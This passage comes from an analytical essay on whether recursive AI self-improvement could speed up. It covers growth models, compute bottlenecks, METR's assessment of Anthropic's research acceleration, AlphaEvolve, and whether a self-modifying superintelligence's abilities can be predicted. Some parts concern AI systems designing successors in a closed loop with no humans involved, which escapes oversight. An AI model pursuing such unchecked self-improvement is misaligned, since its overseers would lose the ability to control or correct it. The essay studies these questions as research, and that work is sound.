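| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |

At *r* = 1.5, even infinitely many doublings take a limited time:

6 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 29 months

In the model, software becomes infinitely good at that point. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general version of the condition. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself becomes infinite in finite time only if that power is greater than 1. Here research accumulates at a rate proportional to *R<sup>r</sup>*, so the power is *r*.

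Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. They estimate very roughly that this is close to the current yearly rate of progress from software and hardware together. Predicting how capable systems will be in a year therefore requires knowing the starting speed as well as *r*.

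### Why growth would stop short of the limit

Software can't improve infinitely by month 29, because a fixed stock of computers can run only a finite number of different programs. One of those programs must be the best, so *r* has to fall as software approaches it. New software also can't take effect faster than the computers can run it. Eth and Davidson mention a more immediate delay, since training each new generation of AI could take months. The doublings in the 29-month series soon become shorter than that. The tenth would take about three weeks, and the twentieth about two days.

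*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), another Forethought paper, adds a ceiling to the model by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* after each doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, or about a billionfold improvement. Each doubling then lowers *r* by 0.04. After five doublings, when software is only 32 times better than at the start, *r* has fallen to 1 and progress begins to slow. If *r* starts at 3.6 instead, progress accelerates for almost 22 doublings, or about a three-millionfold improvement.

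Nobody knows how efficient AI could become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all AI research. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations over a lifetime of learning, and assume that training this first AI takes 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching human efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They expect further gains because a machine could learn from more and better data than any person gets, but they admit that their estimate of those gains is largely guesswork.

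### Estimates of *r*

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from an analysis of computer vision by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and make five adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
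| The supply of computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to find new ideas for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

Only the first figure directly measures returns to research, and most of the adjustments are large enough to change the answer. Without the doubling in the second row, for example, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and the model would predict a slowdown. Without the adjustment in the last row, the estimate would be 1.7. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. That seems to reflect their uncertainty reasonably, but another careful author could easily have arrived at 40%.

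Another way to estimate *r* is to compare growth rates. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the one for research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures, taking research effort to have roughly tripled each year. Estimates of the yearly growth factor for efficiency include 1.5 for small models, 2.5 or 3 for the main training of large ones, and 3.5 or 10 for the whole process of building a model. These give values of *r* from 0.4 to 2.1, again with 1 well inside the range.

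For comparison, Thorstad cites a rise in chip research of about 14% for each doubling of chip density, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. If software had returns like that, acceleration would be very likely. But computers have never designed new chips without human help, and each generation of chips also needed new factories.

### The initial jump

Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends at least as much on what happens when research becomes fully automated as on *r*. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally good copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the supply of computing power stays constant. They estimate a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

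Their median assumption is that software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. They estimate that software has supplied about half of recent progress and more computing power the other half. A year at eight times the usual speed would therefore bring eight years' worth of software progress, equal to four years of progress overall. This would pass the three-year mark even if *r* were exactly 1 and progress did not accelerate after the initial jump. They also account for many researchers getting in each other's way, which weakens the feedback. With their median assumptions, each doubling at *r* = 1.2 takes about 97% as long as the one before.

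The evidence for the factor of eight is rather thin. Small surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28, and a simple formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation. They treat anything from 2 to 32 as plausible.

### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

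A *compute bottleneck* occurs when the computing power available for experiments limits progress, however many researchers there are. How serious it is depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do, but if it is above 1, they can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run.

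A standard formula for combining the two inputs, with equal weight on each, is

research per month = (½*L<sup>q</sup>* + ½*E<sup>q</sup>*)<sup>1/*q*</sup>

where *L* is labour, *E* is the computing power for experiments, and *q* is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*.) Suppose both inputs start at 1 and only labour increases. Davidson and Houlden's 30 copies at 30 times the speed amount to 900 times as much labour.

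| Elasticity | Research with 9 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4 | 240 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research, and the feedback would die out whatever the value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and say that this assumption matters a great deal. With an elasticity of 1, experiments reduce the benefit of extra labour but never cap it, and their definition of *r* already accounts for the reduction.

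The table also shows why ordinary experience can't settle the question. With nine times the labour, the three cases differ by a factor of about two, but with 900 times the labour they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that they would work about 40% slower with a tenth of their computing power. That suggests a fairly mild bottleneck, but none of these researchers had seen a laboratory's labour grow 900-fold without any increase in computing power.

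Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how leading AI companies responded to changing prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more computing per researcher. One fit to the data gave an elasticity above 1, which would make labour and computing power substitutes. A second fit, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models, gave an elasticity below 1, which would make them complements.

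An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by buying 16 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is 2, because 16 is four squared. But suppose the largest models now also take 16 times as much computing to train, and only experiments close to that size are informative. The company then runs the same number of useful experiments per researcher as before, even though each costs four times as much relative to wages (16 times the computing at a quarter of the price), so the elasticity is 0.

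So the disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work at full size. If they can, better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, and AI researchers could run more experiments on the same computers. Eth and Davidson rely on this as a way around the bottleneck. If small experiments can't show what will work at full size, a fixed supply of computing means a fixed number of useful experiments for models of a given size.

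Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, which found that past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without bigger computers to run them on. But researchers had growing supplies of computing power over that period, so they had good reason to look for ideas that work best at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for other ideas and find them. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates of the elasticity inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive but much more informative than past prices.

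### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first appeared in July 2026, applies the same kind of model to AI that does only part of the research. Its nine authors define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. This requires that

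(returns to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. In the simple model above, AI does all the research and research grows in proportion to software, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only *r* is left.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, making training 1% more efficient raised the score by about 0.065 points, so gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. They set the returns to research at 1, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a system that scores one point higher increases research effort by at least 15%.

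To see whether this is happening, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The feedback would then be a little over half as strong as the threshold requires. To reach it, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

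The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and a faster engineer still has to wait for experiments. But the effect of each extra point is probably also rising, because early models were almost no help with research. The average over the whole period could be below 15% while the latest point has a larger effect.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is the highest estimate, and research effort triples, then the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. If efficiency improves only 2.5 times, the threshold rises to about 18%. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR, call their calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper explains clearly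 what would have to change for one to begin, but we can't tell from the available numbers how close that is.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that part a hundred times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by slightly less than half, and almost no further gain is possible until somebody improves the other part. Some of the tasks where AI will probably help most, such as making existing code run faster, can also only be improved so far. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

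The gains may also stay narrow. The feedback requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms, so this ability could accelerate while others, such as running a business, improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Delays and sharing between organisations

The growth models above let each improvement affect research immediately. In practice a company has to test an idea, train a new model with it, check the model and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model and defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease. It is

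reproduction number = (share of the gain that survives development × boost to research) / rate at which progress gets harder

If the reproduction number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In the simple model with constant returns, the reproduction number equals *r* when every gain survives development.

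The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how fast improvement can accelerate. However much research a company does, each development cycle can multiply a small extra improvement by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the improvement grows by at most 20% per cycle and takes almost two years to double. This corrects the infinite series, in which the doublings become arbitrarily short. To speed up growth further, developers would have to shorten the cycle.

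Burtsev also distinguishes fast progress from strong feedback. Hiring more people or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't show that a system has passed the threshold. A system that has just passed it may look no different from before, because the effect builds up slowly at first. Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of the 96 it would take without feedback. He chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the dates are not forecasts.

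Sharing research can push a group of organisations over the threshold when none of them would cross it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so each one's improvements would shrink every cycle if it worked alone. Each improvement in one laboratory also adds 0.4 of its value to research at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both improve by 1, each then improves by 1.1 in the next cycle, with 0.7 coming from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, and the improvements continue to grow from cycle to cycle.

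Measurements inside a single company, like the comparison of Anthropic's models, could therefore underestimate feedback across the industry. Burtsev runs scenarios in which an open network of laboratories gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years with more research effort. However, he also gave the laboratories different internal feedback and delays in the two cases, so sharing doesn't account for the whole difference. Nobody has measured how much an improvement at one AI company helps the others.

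### Software and hardware loops

All the models so far hold the supply of computers fixed, to find out whether better software alone is enough to speed up self-improvement. In reality, there are other feedback loops. AI can help engineers design better chips and manufacturers produce more of them, and AI companies can spend their growing revenue on chips.

These loops are slower because they involve making chips and building factories. Burtsev's limit shows how much this matters. With a reproduction number of 2, a small improvement could at best double every six months in a software loop with a six-month cycle. A hardware loop with a three-year cycle and the same reproduction number would need at least three years. (Both cycle lengths are only illustrations.)

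The slower loops can still determine whether progress accelerates at all. When Cunningham and colleagues include the effects of revenue and investment, the condition becomes that the separate loops must add up to more than 1. The 9% figure implies a value of about 0.56 for the software loop. If buying more computing power and data contributed another 0.44, progress would sustain itself even though software alone fell short. No one has good estimates for these economic loops, partly because AI companies have paid for most of their computers with investors' money instead of revenue.

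More computers would also ease the bottleneck on experiments. Burtsev considers a case in which superintelligence takes 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. The hundredfold increase would then take 18 years, so a lack of hardware could slow progress even if the software were very good. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, the same increase would take less than four years, if companies could keep finding enough money, electricity and places to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

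## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

The most direct measurements come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving program code. Google has used it to save computing power in its data centres, shorten the training of its Gemini models and simplify a chip circuit. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a weak feedback loop. The best evidence for AI research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

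### AlphaEvolve

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve keeps the better programs in a database. In each round, it gives a few of them to Gemini, which proposes edits to particular lines. The evaluator scores the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates take little time, and promising programs are added to the database. This is the same cycle as in the squares exercise, with a language model's suggestions in place of random flips and swaps.

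Google's data centres constantly assign jobs to machines. A machine whose memory is full can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that scores how well each job fits the resources left on each machine. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system, the formula is now in regular use and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Engineers can read the formula and see how it works, which nobody has fully managed with Thompson's tone detector.

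Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the software has to cut into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a way of choosing the blocks that made this code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code originally took about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still gave the right answers. But the software Google uses later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

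These numbers are more reliable than most in this subject because engineers can time code with and without the change. But they come from the company that built the system, and they cover only tasks that a computer can score. The gains are also small. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated, it would take roughly 250 such 1% savings in training to cover the 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said the loop takes months to produce a better AlphaEvolve. People also choose the problems, write the evaluators and train the next Gemini.

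### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Nobody has comparable figures for the rest of AI research. Leading developers don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

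METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, partly fills this gap for one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, computing power used for training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic declined a few requests for data.

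METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate. Most staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

### How the index works and how it could mislead

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind is useful because single tests wear out. Once models score 95% on a test, it can hardly distinguish a good model from a much better one. Epoch's index therefore gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

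expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *s* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. If *s* is 0.1, a model 10 points above a test's difficulty should score about 73%, one 30 points above it 95%, and one 50 points above it 99%. The last 20 points hardly show on this test but would show clearly on a harder one. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of real scores. Models that took different tests can then go on one scale, provided enough of the tests overlap.

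METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and after October 2025. Thomas illustrates the comparison with invented numbers in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, where an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30 has doubled its rate. METR measured a ratio of 1.9 between the new rate and the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

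Doubling the rate of improvement on this scale could much more than double the gain in training efficiency. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, each point on Epoch's index corresponds to about 15% more efficient training. If the same held for Anthropic's version, 15 points would mean an eightfold gain in efficiency and 30 points a 66-fold gain. However, we can't tell from the index whether a model 30 points higher is hardly more useful than one 15 points higher, twice as useful, or ten times as useful.

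The confidence interval also leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

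The estimate depends heavily on a few recent models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing one large jump, at the model Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after. For example, a jump of 15 points on top of the usual 15 would double one year's progress but leave the next year's unchanged. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. Since a few models changed the estimate this much, it could also fall again.

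The tests may make the models look better than they are. A computer or a language model has to be able to grade the answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the acceleration may therefore not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Gradable tasks are also the easiest for developers to train models on. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it noted that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

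### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 1.9, then AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. The new rate is therefore 1.9 times the old one, but only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI.

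AI's effect on research alone could be larger, because some progress comes from buying more computers. Davidson and Houlden estimated that growing computing power has supplied about half of recent progress. If it kept supplying the same amount at Anthropic, the contribution from research rose from 0.5 to 1.4, on a scale where the earlier total pace of progress is 1. Without AI, that contribution would have been about 0.7, so AI would have roughly doubled the pace of research.

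METR reached its figure partly by elimination. It was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. Good ideas usually get harder to find, so some other input to research must have increased a great deal for progress to speed up. AI assistance is an obvious candidate, but so are more staff, better data and a few lucky discoveries. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Readers can't see its breakdown of the causes, so the 80% is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

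METR also found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments over the next twelve months. This matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that more AI researchers would speed up progress for long. But METR had little confidence in its conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and might have changed again with another few weeks.

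Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's full text was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This concern is reasonable, and the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

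METR described much of the removed evidence as open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The estimate still deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, because outsiders with no payment at stake saw the data and were free to reach a lower number. But it deserves less weight than a result that other researchers have been able to reanalyse.

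### The companies' own measures

Anthropic had published a more cautious estimate in August 2026, in a report on the risks of its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

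METR published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's earlier review (2026) of Anthropic's February report was harsher. It found the report's conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

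Companies fall back on such surveys partly because their better tests no longer help. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that further improvement hardly shows. METR has had similar trouble with publicly available models. Its late-November post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

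Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted, so the rise may partly reflect bias in how its models rate each other's work. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed some human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

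The share of research tasks that AI does doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI takes over a quarter of the work on a project, but that work wasn't holding the project up, the project will finish on the same day unless people use the time they no longer spend writing code to work on the part that was causing the delay.

### Lines of code and opinion polls

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that this increase implies coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried.

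The formula that economists use for combining labour and experiments shows why. If code and everything else a researcher does count equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the amount of everything else stays the same, then eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This assumes that an average new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If it is worth half as much, the formula gives 2, and if it is worth a quarter, 1.4. New lines may be worth less because a program that writes code in seconds makes it tempting to add features that nobody would previously have bothered to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

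Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

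Both figures could be right. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time between an idea and a better model, and waiting for training runs and experiments takes up the other 45%. If the work goes 12 times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole process takes about half as long. But it is at least as likely that the employees are overestimating.

METR (2025) recruited experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI was making them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The result applies only to the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show that today's tools slow people down, but it still gives good reason to suspect that people misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) later found such trials harder to run, partly because many programmers no longer want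 to work without AI. The best method for checking what people say about AI has therefore become less reliable as AI's effect has grown.

### Help for researchers or a closed loop?

In a closed loop, AI systems would choose the research questions, run the experiments, judge the results and train their own successors. At Anthropic, people are still involved in every step. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by working independently. METR concluded that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Sarma and colleagues, working from public information, found no system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

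Self-improving agents have gained most on work that a test can score, and no such test exists for choosing a research question. An AI system that can build anything a researcher describes greatly helps someone who knows what is worth building, but without that person it may produce a lot of competent work that doesn't advance research.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that each further step takes so many more resources that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could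 be the next to do so, and that the subject needs better data.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. Within six weeks, better data from METR counted against that, at least for one company and one kind of task. METR's results are weaker evidence against his main claim. By Cunningham and colleagues' central calibration, self-sustaining feedback would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold between those two Claude models. If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that is still far less than tenfold. Mowshowitz reads the same results much more pessimistically and thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away.

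The two readings differ over what happens next, and one year of data at a roughly doubled rate fits either. A company that has just given good AI tools to its whole staff could speed up a lot once and then continue at the new rate. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, each new model should raise the rate again, even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before. Telling which reading is right would take more assessments like METR's, over several generations of models, with enough of the evidence published for others to check.

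## Can the abilities of such a system be predicted in principle?

More assessments like METR's would help show where the present trend is heading. But several researchers argue that data can support only limited predictions, because a system that is more intelligent than people, or that keeps rewriting itself, is unpredictable in principle. Some of their arguments are sound, but most concern what a system will do and have little bearing on how capable it will become.

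### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the shortest argument that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The argument's doubtful step is from predicting a machine's decisions to matching its intelligence. This step is valid if intelligence means the quality of one's decisions, and if the person predicts all of the machine's decisions, without help, as fast as the machine makes them. Predicting only some of them doesn't show equal intelligence, because even a weak chess player can predict a grandmaster's move when there is only one way out of check.

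Being able to predict a system's moves slowly doesn't show that the predictor is as capable as the system. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. A reader commenting on Arbital's encyclopedia page *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone could in theory work through the same calculations on paper. At one position a second, this would take about six years for each second of Deep Blue's thinking. The person would eventually predict the move perfectly, but nobody would call them as good at chess as Deep Blue. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict the move much faster, without knowing how to play.

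The proof shows only that no unaided person can predict, in real time, every decision of a machine that decides better than anyone. This is true almost by definition, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim much more. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. The proof can't show that a machine's level of ability is unpredictable, because its premise is that the machine is superhuman.

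Unpredictable behaviour also does not imply high ability. Turing's program on the Manchester computer could do almost nothing, yet he defied anyone to predict its replies. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rough rule, that a system surprises an observer in proportion to the gap in intelligence between them. This rule fails in noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence could not surprise an adult who knows the best moves.

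### Vinge's principle

Vinge's principle is that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into this problem when he tried to write about something like a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." If you could predict Deep Blue's chess moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore couldn't foresee its moves without a machine's help, but they could still expect it to win.

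LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how you can predict that a system will win without being able to predict its moves. It compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If you have no idea, you might give each of 20 moves a 5% chance. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a good one you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

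In a game of 40 moves with 20 options each, Deep Blue could play about 10<sup>52</sup> different sequences of moves. You have practically no chance of guessing which one it will play, but you can be almost certain of the result, because you know either how the program chooses its moves or how it has done in past games. Chess ratings are based only on past results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

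Vinge's principle explains why we can forecast the outcome once we know a system's ability and its goal, but it gives no way to forecast the ability of the next version. Somebody still has to find out how strong that version is. A program that has just rewritten itself has no results yet, so its old rating may be too high or too low.

The program that does the rewriting has a similar problem. According to LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, an agent that designs a more intelligent successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers did. It can rely only on general statements, such as that every action the successor takes will have passed a certain check. The Löb obstacle makes some of these statements impossible to prove.

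Outcomes outside chess are also less clear than a win or a loss. Yampolskiy points out that many paths can lead to the same goal, most of them with harmful side effects, so we can know that a system will succeed without knowing what else will happen. But he also quotes Nick Bostrom's reply to Vinge, who had compared the future after superintelligence to an opaque wall. Bostrom thought one could predict some features of that future from economic rationality and from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. These forecasts depend on assumptions that could easily fail, such as that builders can give a machine the values they intend, but someone can have reasons for a forecast without knowing the machine's individual decisions.

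### Undecidability and self-modifying programs

Undecidability is a more serious limit because no amount of intelligence or computing power removes it. The halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to programs that rewrite themselves as well as to fixed ones. So no single method can correctly predict, for every self-modifying program, whether it will ever reach a given level of ability.

Unlike Vinge's principle, this does concern the ceiling. It also concerns pace, though less directly. We can find out whether a program will reach some level within a billion steps by running it that long and testing it. But no formula gives, for every program, a waiting time after which we can safely conclude that it will never get there. If such a formula existed, we could solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

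We can still analyse useful classes of programs. For example, a program might be free to rewrite everything except a small checker, which rejects any new version that comes without a proof that it will never delete a user's files. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too, even though nobody knows what they will look like. The checker will reject some safe versions that lack a proof, so the system may improve more slowly.

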